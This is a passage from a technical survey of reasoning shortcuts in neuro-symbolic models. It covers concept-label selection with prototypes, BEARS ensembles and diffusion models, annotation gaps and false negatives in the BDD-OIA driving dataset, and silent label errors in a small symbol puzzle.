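In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues name clusterability as the method's main limitation and warn that it may fail where concepts are entangled or have no clear visual form. They list both prototypes and plain concept labels among the methods that do not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

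### Soft symbol grounding

With prototypes, a designer still has to turn each task's rules into a loss that a network can train on. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, from September 2026, removes this step. Its method, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes but replaces the task loss with a list of possible solutions:

1. Before training, a solver or generator lists concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For digit addition, these are the 100 ordered pairs, grouped by sum.
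2. For each training example, the method selects combinations that give the correct answer and keeps the ones to which the prototypes assign the highest probability (up to 20 for the digits).
3. As training proceeds, it proposes a replacement for each candidate. It always accepts a more probable one and sometimes a less probable one, which lets it escape a bad start.
4. It weights the candidates by their probability and trains the network to match the resulting distribution for each concept.

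The last step is simpler for the digits because the network trains only on the best candidate. In the example with the 4 and the 6, that candidate is 4+6, even though the network initially ranked 9 above 4 for the first image.

Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with the prototype version of the Semantic Loss and with an earlier soft-grounding method that has no prototypes. The third task, Visual Sudoku, asks whether a 4×4 board of handwritten digits is valid. The scores are concept accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

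| Task | Labelled images | Earlier soft grounding | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| Visual Sudoku | 4 | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | not tested | 91.5 | 90.3 |

The earlier method used none of the labelled images, so the rise from 27.3 to 96.4 again combines the effect of the labels with that of the method. The two prototype models make a fairer comparison, in which Soft-PNet does better only on MNIST-EvenOdd. Its main advantage is convenience, because the same loss works for every task and an epoch takes half as long on Visual Sudoku.

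The 85.4 is well below the 98% that Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported for this model on the same task. Their standard deviation was 1 point. In the new runs it is 17, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that learned shortcuts. The two studies chose different labelled images and altered them differently, which may explain the gap. One label per digit does not reliably prevent shortcuts, even on a task where two labels suffice in theory.

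In an ablation on Visual Sudoku, digit accuracy depended heavily on the rest of the training. It fell from 98.6% to 90.0% when the prototypes were not used to score candidates, and to 73.0% when training kept the prototypes but used only one candidate per board. Galván-López and colleagues leave driving scenes to future work.

### Is a label for every concept wasteful?

One labelled image per concept is often more than the minimum needed to rule out reasoning shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd needs labels for only one even and one odd digit, so eight of the ten labels are redundant. In Visual Sudoku, any renaming of the four digits keeps valid boards valid, which gives 23 shortcuts. Excluding them all takes three labels, so only one of the four is redundant.

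The Kand-Logic rule gives the same answers if the shapes are swapped with each other, the colours are swapped with each other, or shape is swapped with colour. If different values must get different names, three labelled objects, such as a red square, a red circle and a yellow square, rule out these swaps. A red square, a yellow circle and a blue triangle would not be enough, although they cover every shape and colour once, because a "shape" network that used only colour and a "colour" network that used only shape could fit all the labels.

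These minimums assume that the network already groups the images correctly and only needs names for the groups. A labelled image also helps the network form the groups, so it can be useful even when it is not needed to name one. Experiments with missing labels suggest this. If a concept value has no labelled image, Andolfi and Giunchiglia place its prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 94 to 65 with one unlabelled value and to 42 with two. In theory, the loss should have been much smaller when only one of three shapes lacked a label, because its name follows by elimination.

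The random placement may cause part of the drop. The published algorithm draws a new point in every training episode, so the network has no stable target for the missing value.

The experiments also chose the unlabelled values at random, so they don't test whether well-chosen labels would do better. On MNIST-EvenOdd, two randomly chosen digits are both even or both odd four times out of nine. When they are, the other five digits keep all six of their possible readings. A proper test would train the same prototype model once with labels on 4 and 9 and once with labels on 4 and 6. Neither prototype paper makes this comparison. Takemura and colleagues do select labels, using a solver's list of solutions, but they don't train a network on them.

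## Kandinsky patterns: using the model's uncertainty to choose what to label

Takemura and colleagues choose labels from a complete list of solutions, which a solver can rarely produce for a large task. Trained networks can also show which concepts are still ambiguous. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues tried this on a puzzle about coloured shapes in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. Concept accuracy passed 90% with 50 labelled objects chosen by their method, but levelled off near 75% when they chose objects at random.

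### The puzzle

The task is a variant of Kandinsky Patterns, a set of computer-generated images. Each example has three images with three objects each, and every object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The colours in an image can be all the same, all different, or two alike and one different, and so can the shapes. The first two images share such a pattern, and the model must decide whether the third continues it. For instance, if the first two images each contain three different colours, a third image with three different colours is correct whatever its shapes.

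There are 4,000 training examples, which contain 36,000 objects. The same small network processes each object separately and predicts its colour and shape.

As in Kand-Logic, the answers stay the same if we rename the colours (six ways), rename the shapes (six ways) or exchange colour and shape. These changes combine into $6 \times 6 \times 2 = 72$ maps, 71 of which are shortcuts. In one shortcut the researchers observed, the network called every red object a square, every blue object a circle and every yellow object a triangle.

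### The labelling loop

In *active learning*, the model's own predictions determine which examples a person labels:

1. Train the model on the task labels and any concept labels collected so far.
2. Measure how uncertain the model is about the concepts of each unlabelled example.
3. Ask an annotator to label the most uncertain ones.
4. Add the answers to the concept loss and train again.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 bits when the model is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely values and 2 bits for four.

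The BEARS paper proposes two selection rules. One picks the example $x_i$ with the highest entropy over its whole concept vector, $H(p(C \mid x_i))$, for dense annotation. The other picks the example and concept with the highest entropy, $H(p(C_j \mid x_i))$, for a single label.

The car example from the first section shows how the rules differ. Suppose an image contains only a pedestrian. A model gives probability 1/2 to "red light, no pedestrian", 1/2 to "pedestrian, no red light", and 0 to a green light. The whole vector has an entropy of 1 bit, so the first rule may select this image, and the annotator would label all three concepts. Under the single-concept rule, the annotator would label only the red light or the pedestrian, since each has an entropy of 1 bit and the green light has an entropy of 0. Either label determines the other concept, so two of the three labels in the dense annotation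 are unnecessary.

### Why one network's confidence misleads

Neither rule works if the model is certain about wrong concepts, and ordinary predictors usually are. On MNIST-Half, the addition task with the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. A network would get this score if it read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly. DeepProbLog's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 for the sums but 0.69 for the digits. The digit predictions have so little uncertainty that entropy can't distinguish a misread 3 from a correctly read 0.

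The architecture is part of the cause. Most predictors treat the concepts as independent given the image, so the probability of a combination of concepts is the product of their individual probabilities. This makes the calculations much faster, but van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the training loss then pushes networks towards overconfidence.

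Two-bit XOR, the two-bit parity task from earlier, shows why. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the answer is 1. A shared network can fit the task labels by reading both digits correctly or by flipping both. A model that reflected this ambiguity would give probability 1/2 to (0, 1) and 1/2 to (1, 0). But a model that predicts the digits independently, and gives each value probability 1/2, must give probability 1/4 to each of the four pairs. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) violate the rule, so half of the probability goes to the wrong answer. As with three-bit parity, such a model reaches the optimum only if it is certain about every digit. Training therefore removes the uncertainty, and the network learns one of the two readings by chance. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 runs in which every network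 solved the task and 11 of them had flipped the digits.

The same paper proves that independent predictions can represent such ambiguity only in rare cases, when the ambiguous concepts can vary freely without changing the answer. For example, both values of the driving concept "follow" always lead to the same action, so a network can give each a probability of 1/2 without increasing the task loss, although the loss doesn't require it to.

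Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that assuming independence is not a problem in typical tasks. Their test used a rule that gives 0 only when both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that a shared network has no shortcuts under this rule, so there is no ambiguity to represent. Independence even helped in that test. The independent model read 99.9% of the digits correctly, compared with 69% for a network that predicted each pair as a whole. The assumption causes problems when shortcuts remain, which is when an annotator needs the uncertainty.

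### An ensemble that has to disagree

BEARS trains several extractors and averages their concept probabilities. Each extractor still treats concepts as independent, but the average can represent dependencies between them. If one extractor reads the XOR digits correctly and another flips them, the average gives probability 1/2 to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and zero to the invalid pairs.

The extractors are trained one after another. Number $t$ maximises

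$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $p_t$ is its own prediction and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights.

- The first term is the log-probability of the correct answer, which keeps every extractor accurate on the task.
- The second term rewards an extractor for predicting different concepts from the average of the ensemble, itself included. For the second extractor, it is 0 if both agree and $\log 2$ if they are certain of different combinations. It can never exceed $\log t$.
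- The third term rewards uncertainty within a single extractor. The researchers set its weight to zero for the digit tasks, where it made almost no difference.

Suppose all the extractors fit the task labels and every concept label so far, but two of them disagree about a concept in some image. A label for that concept will contradict at least one of them, so it is a symmetry-breaking label. Agreement, however, doesn't prove that a concept is right, because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

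On MNIST-Half, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's calibration error for the digits from 0.69 to 0.37. A standard ensemble, which lacks the term for concept disagreement, lowered it only to 0.64. The share of correctly read digits stayed at 43%, since ensembling adds no new information about the digits.

BEARS was uncertain about every digit except 0, which the paper presents as the desired result. But the equation 0+1=1 also determines the 1, and the paper's appendix lists 1 among the digits that shortcuts don't affect. The uncertainty about 1 is therefore unwarranted, perhaps because the diversity term kept some extractors from reaching the best task loss. An annotator who used this uncertainty to choose what to label would waste labels on 1s.

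### Fifty labelled objects

For the Kandinsky experiment, the researchers first gave DeepProbLog labels for ten red squares. The network couldn't learn the task without concept labels, but with these ten it reached the best possible task accuracy through a shortcut.

One query then revealed the colour and shape of one object, which makes two concept labels. Each round labelled the ten objects with the highest entropy

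$$H(s, c \mid x) = -\sum_{i,j} p(s_i, c_j \mid x) \log p(s_i, c_j \mid x),$$

where $s_i$ is a shape and $c_j$ a colour. This is the whole-vector rule applied to one object instead of all nine. Plain DeepProbLog multiplies its shape and colour probabilities to get $p(s_i, c_j \mid x)$, while BEARS averages these products over five extractors.

After 50 queries, or five rounds, the BEARS model exceeded 90% concept accuracy. Plain entropy did no better than random choice, and both levelled off at around 75%. All three versions had high task accuracy, so task accuracy did not reveal the difference in concept accuracy. By the time 70 objects had labels, both DeepProbLog and BEARS had learned the colours, so the remaining difference was mainly in the shapes. The paper reports averages over five random starts, but gives no separate number of runs for this experiment.

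### Random labels should have been enough

Given the number of shortcuts, the plateau at 75% is surprising. Labelling one red square reduces the 72 maps to 8. The remaining maps can still swap the names of the other two colours, the names of the other two shapes, or the roles of colour and shape. Labelling nine more red squares excludes none of these maps.

An ensemble that covered all eight maps equally would have zero entropy for red squares and 2 bits for each of the other eight kinds of object. Given a red circle, for example, it would assign probability 1/4 to each of red circle, red triangle, blue square and yellow square. The entropy rule would therefore never select another red square for labelling. Labelling two well-chosen objects, such as a red circle and a blue square, would leave only the intended map.

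By this count, choosing objects at random should work almost as well. If all nine kinds are equally common, ten random objects exclude all seven remaining shortcuts with probability above 99.99%. A flexible extractor can also learn maps outside the 72, but labelling at least one object of every kind excludes any shortcut that treats all objects of a kind alike. Fifty random objects include every kind with probability of about 97.5%.

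A shortage of symmetry-breaking labels therefore can't explain the plateau. As with the even and odd digits, the network must have either failed to fit its labels or failed to generalise from them to other objects of the same kind. The second seems plausible here because DeepProbLog had trouble with shapes, and the extractor has no convolutional layers, which help a network recognise a shape despite small changes in position.

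This also makes it hard to say why BEARS did better. The BEARS version changed both the choice of objects to label and the model that learned from them. An average of five extractors may be more accurate than one extractor even with the same labels, and the weight of the concept loss also differed (10 for BEARS, 25 for DeepProbLog). The experiment didn't include a BEARS ensemble trained with labels for randomly chosen objects, so it supports BEARS as a whole but doesn't show how much the selection rule contributes.

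A fixed labelling plan would have been another useful baseline. The prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons* did well on a similar Kandinsky task with only one labelled object of each kind. Anyone who can list the kinds in advance can label one of each without measuring uncertainty.

### What the ensemble costs

According to the BEARS paper, 5 to 10 extractors are usually enough, though the researchers used 20 for driving scenes. Training each new extractor also requires the predictions of all the earlier ones. On MNIST-Half, the fifth took nearly seven times as long per batch as plain DeepProbLog. Active learning repeats this training with every round of labels, so it is worthwhile only where annotation is expensive.

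The whole-vector rule also becomes more computationally demanding. With independent concepts, one can add up the entropies of the individual concepts. This doesn't work for an average of several extractors, and an exact calculation for the 21 yes-or-no driving concepts has to cover about two million combinations per image. The single-concept rule avoids this problem.

The objective also doesn't guarantee diversity. If the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are too small, the extractors tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the extractors may solve the task badly. For Kandinsky, the researchers set $\gamma_1$ to 0.01, although the range they report searching starts at 0.1. They selected the weights by task loss and diversity, so the tuning needs no concept labels.

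Ranking objects individually can also select redundant ones. The ten most uncertain objects may all be blue circles, and once one is labelled, labelling the other nine adds little. Selecting one object of each uncertain kind would avoid this.

### One model instead of five

A single network can represent the ambiguity if it doesn't treat the concepts as independent. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) builds such a network from a *masked diffusion model*, which starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them step by step. In the XOR example, it might first reveal the left digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The next step uses that value, so if the left digit is 0, the right one must be 1. The two valid pairs each get probability 1/2. Predictions within each step are still independent, which keeps the calculations manageable.

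The training loss has three parts. The first trains the network to restore hidden concepts, using combinations of concepts that the network has sampled and that fit the correct answer. The second rewards correct answers, and the third rewards spreading probability widely over the combinations that fit. The training has to include this third part because a more flexible network doesn't spread probability this way by itself. In the XOR experiments, a network that predicted whole pairs of concepts still had a calibration error of 0.45 with the ordinary loss. The error fell to 0.07 when the loss rewarded equal probabilities for all pairs that gave the correct answer.

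The diffusion paper compares its method with BEARS on three tasks, with ten runs each and no concept labels. The concept scores are accuracies for the digits and F1 for the driving task BDD-OIA:

| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS with DeepProbLog | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Concept score | 43 | 43 | 71 |
| | Calibration error | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Concept score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 |
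| | Calibration error | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept score | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The large improvements on the digit tasks depend on how the method computes the spread. For both digit tasks, the table's figures come from a version that uses the rules to consider only combinations that fit the answer. The BDD-OIA figures come from a simpler version, the only one tested on that task. On MNIST-Half, the simpler version had a calibration error of 0.38, no better than BEARS.

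Better calibration should make it easier to choose which labels to collect. The diffusion paper mentions active learning as a possible use, but none of its experiments include it. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues recommend both methods for selecting concept labels, and the only evidence they cite is the original Kandinsky experiment.

A cheaper option is to calculate the ambiguity from the rules. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, take one trained model and average its concept probabilities over a group $G$ of symmetries that leave the answers unchanged:

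$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} \cdot c \mid x).$$

They report better calibration than a diversity-trained ensemble on digit tasks. For Kandinsky, averaging over all 72 renamings would make every kind of object equally uncertain, so the entropy could not rank them. Once a red square has a label, averaging over only the eight renamings that leave red squares unchanged would give the ideal ensemble's entropies without training more extractors, provided the network recognises red squares. The method is exact only if the symmetries hold in the data. It also leaves out shortcuts that merge concepts, because a symmetry group contains only reversible renamings.

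*Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) also selects labels by concept, but for language tasks. A small model learns a network of linked concepts from a large language model, which also provides the labels. The method scores each text concept by concept, combining the small model's uncertainty with measures of how well the selected texts cover the data and how much they differ. Like plain entropy on Kandinsky, the uncertainty score gives low priority to any concept that the small model has learned wrongly but predicts with confidence.

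## Driving scenes: full annotation with gaps and errors

The concept labels discussed so far were scarce but correct. In the driving data set BDD-OIA, each of the roughly 16,000 training frames nominally has labels for all 21 concepts, but many are wrong or mean something other than their names suggest. Even with all of these labels, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of only about 60.

### What the annotators recorded

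Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos. They chose clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, because drivers have few decisions to make on quiet roads. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled every clip with the possible actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right, with lane changes counted as turns) and with 21 yes-or-no explanations.

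Neuro-symbolic researchers later used the explanations as concepts, but Xu and colleagues were interested in the few objects that make a driver act. Annotators could therefore leave out a pedestrian who did not affect the driver's action. The images show eight pedestrians on average, yet only 163 clips have the label "person".

*Right for the Right Reasons* contains two frames with people crossing the road. The label "person" is present in the frame where they are the only reason to stop, but missing in the one where the light is also red. Another frame has the label "rider" although the rider is already far away. The annotators labelled clips, whereas the models see single frames. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a frame labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible.

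Under the rules that Marconato and colleagues used, the car must stop for a red light, a traffic sign or an obstacle, and it can never both stop and move forward. Three concepts allow a left turn (a left-turn lane, a light that permits the turn, a car ahead that is turning left) and three forbid it (no lane on the left, an obstacle there, a solid line). The car may turn left if at least one concept allows it and none forbids it. Right turns work the same way.

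The action labels don't always follow these rules. They mark every possible action, and *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a frame marked with both "move forward" and "slow down", a pair that no combination of concepts can produce. Such frames are probably rare, since the two labels occur 12,491 and 10,432 times, a total of one less than the number of clips.

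### Better concepts, slightly worse actions

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on these data, because it guarantees that the predicted actions obey the rules. A pretrained object detector and one further pretrained layer turn each frame into 2,048 numbers, from which a single network predicts all 21 concepts. The scores are F1 on test frames, averaged over the four actions or the 21 concepts and over ten runs:

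| Model | Concept labels in training | Task F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | none | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, entropy term | none | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog | all | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, entropy term | all | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then frozen | all | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck baseline | all | 70.8 | 62.1 |

These figures are comparable only with each other. Later studies report a concept F1 of 8 to 10 for DeepProbLog without labels, but they used different code and possibly a different averaging method.

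Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 by 21 points and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 6.2 to 0.1. Once every frame had concept labels, the rules and action labels barely improved concept prediction. The frozen extractor, which was trained without action labels, scored 60.3, compared with 60.5 for joint training. Joint training did improve action prediction, where the frozen extractor was 3.4 points worse.

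Adding the concept labels lowered task F1 from 71.4 to 68.2. If only one of the four actions was affected, its F1 fell by about 13 points. Correct labels should not cause this trade-off if the network is flexible enough, because the intended concept map is optimal for both the task loss and the concept loss. A trade-off therefore suggests that the labels conflict with the rules, or that the network can't recognise the concepts well enough.

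Results from two models without fixed rules suggest a conflict between the concept labels and the fixed rules. Sawada and Nakamura's concept bottleneck baseline learns some extra unnamed concepts and computes the actions with a trainable linear layer. It had the best concept score in the table and lost little on the actions. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict actions and explanations together, and it predicted the actions better when it also had to learn the explanations. Neither model has to derive the action from the annotated concepts by a fixed rule. Both also differ from DeepProbLog in other ways, so the comparison is only tentative evidence.

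### A left turn without a reason

On the training frames, concept labels brought the predicted combinations much closer to the annotated ones, except for left turns. Marconato and colleagues attribute this exception to the annotations. In many frames with the action label "turn left", annotators had marked as absent every concept that could justify the turn, and every variant of DeepProbLog also predicted these concepts as absent.

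The rule leaves no room for such a frame:

| Some concept allows the turn | Some concept forbids it | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | turn left |
| yes | yes | no left turn |
| no | no | no left turn |
| no | yes | no left turn |

The annotated concepts put the frame in one of the last two rows, while its action label requires the first.

Xu and colleagues report 5,064 labels for left turns and 838 for lane changes to the left. The three concepts that allow a left turn occur 154, 885 and 365 times, 1,404 in total. Even if no clip had more than one of them, roughly three quarters of the clips with a left turn would have no labelled reason for it.

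What does a network learn from such a frame? Suppose it correctly sees nothing that forbids the turn, and gives the three permitting concepts the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. DeepProbLog then gives the turn the probability

$$t = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3).$$

The task loss is $-\log t$. The concept loss for three labels of "absent" is $-\log(1-p_1) - \log(1-p_2) - \log(1-p_3)$, which equals $-\log(1-t)$. With weight $w$ on the concept loss, the total is

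$$-\log t - w\log(1-t).$$

The task loss pulls $t$ towards 1 and the concept loss pulls it towards 0. Their weighted sum is smallest at $t = 1/(1+w)$, so with $w = 1$ the network gives the turn a probability of one half. If it spreads this probability evenly across the permitting concepts, each has a probability of only 0.21 and counts as absent.

The frozen extractor has no task loss to counteract the concept loss. If one in four similar frames has the label "left-turn lane", the concept loss is lowest when the extractor assigns the lane a probability of 1/4, so it classifies the lane as absent in all of them.

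Wrong annotations can't fully explain the failure, because two of the variants never used the concept labels. The paper doesn't test two other possible explanations. One is that the "or" in the rule lets a network predict a left turn without predicting any of the concepts that permit it. If each of those concepts has a probability of 0.3, for example, the turn has a probability of 0.66. The other is that the pretrained layer, which came from Sawada and Nakamura's work on the same data, had already learned from some of the annotations.

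Some columns may have the wrong names. *Right for the Right Reasons* lists the rare reasons for turning under right turns and the common ones under left turns. Xu and colleagues list them the other way round, so at least one of the two tables is wrong. The obstacle labels also look odd, with 5,255 riders and only 233 cars in scenes that average almost 12 vehicles. If a column has the wrong name, part of the left-turn failure is a naming error, but confirming this would require checking the frames.

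### An error that the rules can't expose

The missing reasons for left turns at least produce a contradiction. A designer can apply the rules to the annotations, compare the result with the action labels and send the mismatches back to annotators. This check doesn't work for the pedestrians at the red light:

| True scene | Annotated concepts | Action under the rules | Action label |
|---|---|---|---|
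| Left-turn lane, nothing in the way | no reason to turn | no left turn | turn left |
| Red light, pedestrians crossing | red light only | stop | stop |

In the second row, the annotation is wrong but the action still follows from it, so a network can fit both the concept and action labels perfectly by reporting pedestrians only when the light isn't red. This is the shortcut from the first section that would endanger people in front of the ambulance, and here the concept labels train the network to use it. The shortcut doesn't lower task accuracy, so errors like this one can't cause the trade-off in the results.

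### Missing labels and false negatives

"Incomplete annotation" can mean three different things, and the counting theory covers only two of them:

| Gap | Effect on the concept loss | Covered by the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| A frame has no concept labels | The frame adds no terms | yes |
| A concept has no labels | The concept adds no terms | yes |
| A concept is present, but the annotation records it as absent | The loss penalises the correct prediction | no |

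The condition from the first section is that $\alpha_i(g) = g_i$ for every $g$ in $S$ and every $i$ in $I$. Unlabelled frames make $S$ smaller and unlabelled concepts make $I$ smaller. More shortcuts may then satisfy the condition, but the identity map always does. A false negative replaces $g_i = 1$ with 0 on the right-hand side, which excludes the identity. For the left turns, no map then fits both the concept labels and the task labels, while for the pedestrians only shortcuts fit both.

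BDD-OIA has labels for every concept, but some are false negatives, and some images have no usable annotations. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a cleaned version that excludes duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations. It contains 11,300 images, about half the original number. This cleaning can't find false negatives in images that have other labels.

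Even perfect labels on every training frame would not be exhaustive. Twenty yes-or-no concepts with no constraints between them have about a million combinations, and 16,000 frames can cover at most 1.5% of them. Whether the network identifies the concepts correctly in the remaining combinations depends on how it generalises.

### Treating a blank as unknown

A false negative often arises when an annotator doesn't mention a concept and the data format stores a 0. *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing labels from negative ones. Its method trains networks with an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines classes and the relations between them. Biologists and doctors use ontologies with tens of thousands of classes, so nobody expects complete labels.

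Moose turns the ontology into a circuit that computes the probability that all its statements hold. Each elementary fact has a weight, which is 1 if an annotator confirmed the fact and 0 if an annotator ruled it out. If annotators could have recorded the fact but didn't, the weight is 1/2, which favours neither answer. For hidden concepts, the weight is the probability that the network predicts.

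Leaving blanks open can make the training signal vanish. Suppose an image has the label "even". In the ontology, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even, but the standard language for large ontologies can't express that every image shows one of the ten digits. A network that reports no digit therefore violates no axiom. To prevent this, Mashkova and colleagues add *closure axioms*, which state that exactly one digit is present and which digits can have which properties.

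The driving rules need closure for the same reason. As Marconato and colleagues print it, the rule for left turns is a one-way implication, which says that the car may turn if something allows the turn and nothing forbids it. A left turn with no permitting concept is consistent with this rule, so the action label doesn't push the network to predict one. Their count of shortcuts assumes the two-way version, in which a turn requires a permitting concept. With the two-way rule and blanks left open, the action label "turn left" would raise the probability of a permitting concept, and no false negative would lower it again.

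Mashkova and colleagues tested Moose on handwritten digits and computer-generated pizzas, not on driving scenes. With labels for one to three properties per image, such as "even" or "prime", it classified 48% of the digits correctly, compared with 13% for a network that learned only from the observed labels, without the ontology. Some digits share all their properties, so no method could have reached 100%. The main comparison doesn't include a version that treats missing labels as false, so it doesn't show how much the weight of 1/2 contributes.

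Discarding the negatives in BDD-OIA wouldn't work either. By the counts in *Right for the Right Reasons*, only 12% of the concept labels in the training frames are positive, and a network that predicted every concept in every frame would fit all of those positives. Confirmed negatives also help exclude shortcuts, as "no red light" did in the simplified car example. Confirming a modest number of absences is probably a better use of annotators' time than recording more positives.

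### What the remaining error consists of

Full annotation left DeepProbLog's concept F1 about 40 points short of perfect. Song and Hoehndorf (2026) help narrow down why in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They reduced BDD-OIA to six concepts and one decision, stop or go, and checked that the rule linking them reproduces 97.1% of the action labels. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 31. Adding traffic knowledge as soft penalties on implausible combinations raised it to 36, and full concept labels raised it to only 46. Action accuracy stayed at about 77% throughout.

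So full labels removed about 15 of the 69 missing points. In the 2023 experiment, they removed 21 of 61. These reductions are a rough estimate of the error due to shortcuts, since labels also help the network to recognise things. The same study included an addition task with two digits, which are easy to recognise. A related model got 98.5% of the sums right with a concept F1 of 21, and full labels raised the F1 to 99. Nearly all of the concept error there came from shortcuts, whereas most of the error in the driving data has other causes.

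In the six-concept version, most of the error arises because the network fails to predict the annotated concepts from the frame, not because the rule contradicts the labels. With the annotated concepts, the rule would choose the right action 97% of the time, but the fully supervised model managed 77%. The network may fail because the objects are hard to recognise, or because the frame doesn't contain the answer, as with the rider who is no longer close. A pedestrian's label can depend on whether the light was red, which makes it harder to predict than whether a person is present.

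The test scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the test labels have the same flaws. A network loses points for correctly reporting pedestrians at a red light when the labels omit them, and gains points for reproducing the annotators' habits. A carefully relabelled test set would resolve much of the uncertainty.

Rare concepts make the scores even harder to interpret. Eight of the 21 concepts are present in fewer than 3% of the training frames, and a network that always predicted "absent" would get 88% of the labels right. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, a pretrained DeepProbLog had a concept accuracy of 82% and a concept F1 of 5.

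Computer-generated scenes avoid the annotators' mistakes. SDD-OIA, the synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA, has the same four actions and 21 concepts. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports results for a vision-language model, which processes images and text, before and after fine-tuning on SDD-OIA's concept labels. Concept accuracy rose from 0% to 37% on ordinary test images and to 32% on images from a different distribution. The initial 0% suggests that an image counts as correct only if all 21 concepts are right. If so, and if the errors are independent, 37% corresponds to about 95% accuracy per concept. The model can evidently learn these concepts fairly well from generated labels, but the drawn scenes are also easier to recognise than real streets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of annotation errors.

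### How many frames to label

The 2023 experiment tested only two conditions, training with no concept labels and training with all of them. *Right for the Right Reasons* used a fixed set of 126 frames with concept labels, chosen so that every concept was present in at least six, and varied how many frames without concept labels were added. As more were added, the concept F1 of standard DeepProbLog fell sharply, and the network used fewer of the possible concept outputs. The concept F1 of the prototype version stayed steady but low.

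More driving data therefore made the concepts worse when the number of concept labels stayed the same. This fits the calculation for even and odd digits, where the effect of the concept loss depended on the share of images with labels. The 126 labelled frames are 0.8% of the full training set. For such a model, the number of labelled frames should grow with the training set, or the concept loss needs a larger weight. Neither experiment tests between 126 and 16,000 labelled frames, where most real annotation budgets would fall.

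## Wrong labels: a worked example and tests on concept bottleneck models

In the driving data, the rules reveal a left turn with no recorded reason, but not a pedestrian missing from the labels at a red light. The puzzle with four symbols and two sums is small enough to show why the two cases differ. All figures for the puzzle are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

### One wrong label in the puzzle

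The intended meanings are (0, 1, 2, 3), the outer and middle pairs each add up to 3, and all meanings differ. Labels on the first and second symbols are enough if both are correct. Suppose the annotator correctly labels the second symbol as 1 but makes a mistake on the first, which is truly 0:

| Label on the first symbol | What follows from the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The last symbol means 0 and the third means 2 | (3, 1, 2, 0) fits everything |
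| 1 | The first and second symbols share a meaning | Contradiction |
| 2 | The last symbol means 1, like the second | Contradiction |

The label 3 is a *silent error* because it selects a shortcut without conflicting with the rules or the other label. The labels 1 and 2 are *detectable errors* because no solution fits both the correct second label and either of them.

The uncertainty sampling of Takemura and colleagues has no protection against a silent error. In the example, the wrong answer "first is 3" rules out the intended solution. The next answer leaves only one solution, so the procedure stops as if it had succeeded.

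Swapping 0 and 3 is a symmetry of the puzzle that leaves 1 in place, so labelling the second symbol as 1 doesn't break it. A wrong label goes undetected when it follows a symmetry that the other labels leave unbroken. Mislabelling the second symbol as 2 goes undetected, while mislabelling it as 0 or 3 leads to a contradiction.

A drawback of using as few labels as possible is that each label can be wrong in at least one way that nothing else reveals. If no label in a set is redundant, removing any one of them makes at least one shortcut possible again, and that shortcut gives the unlabelled symbol a wrong meaning. An annotator who records exactly that meaning selects the shortcut.

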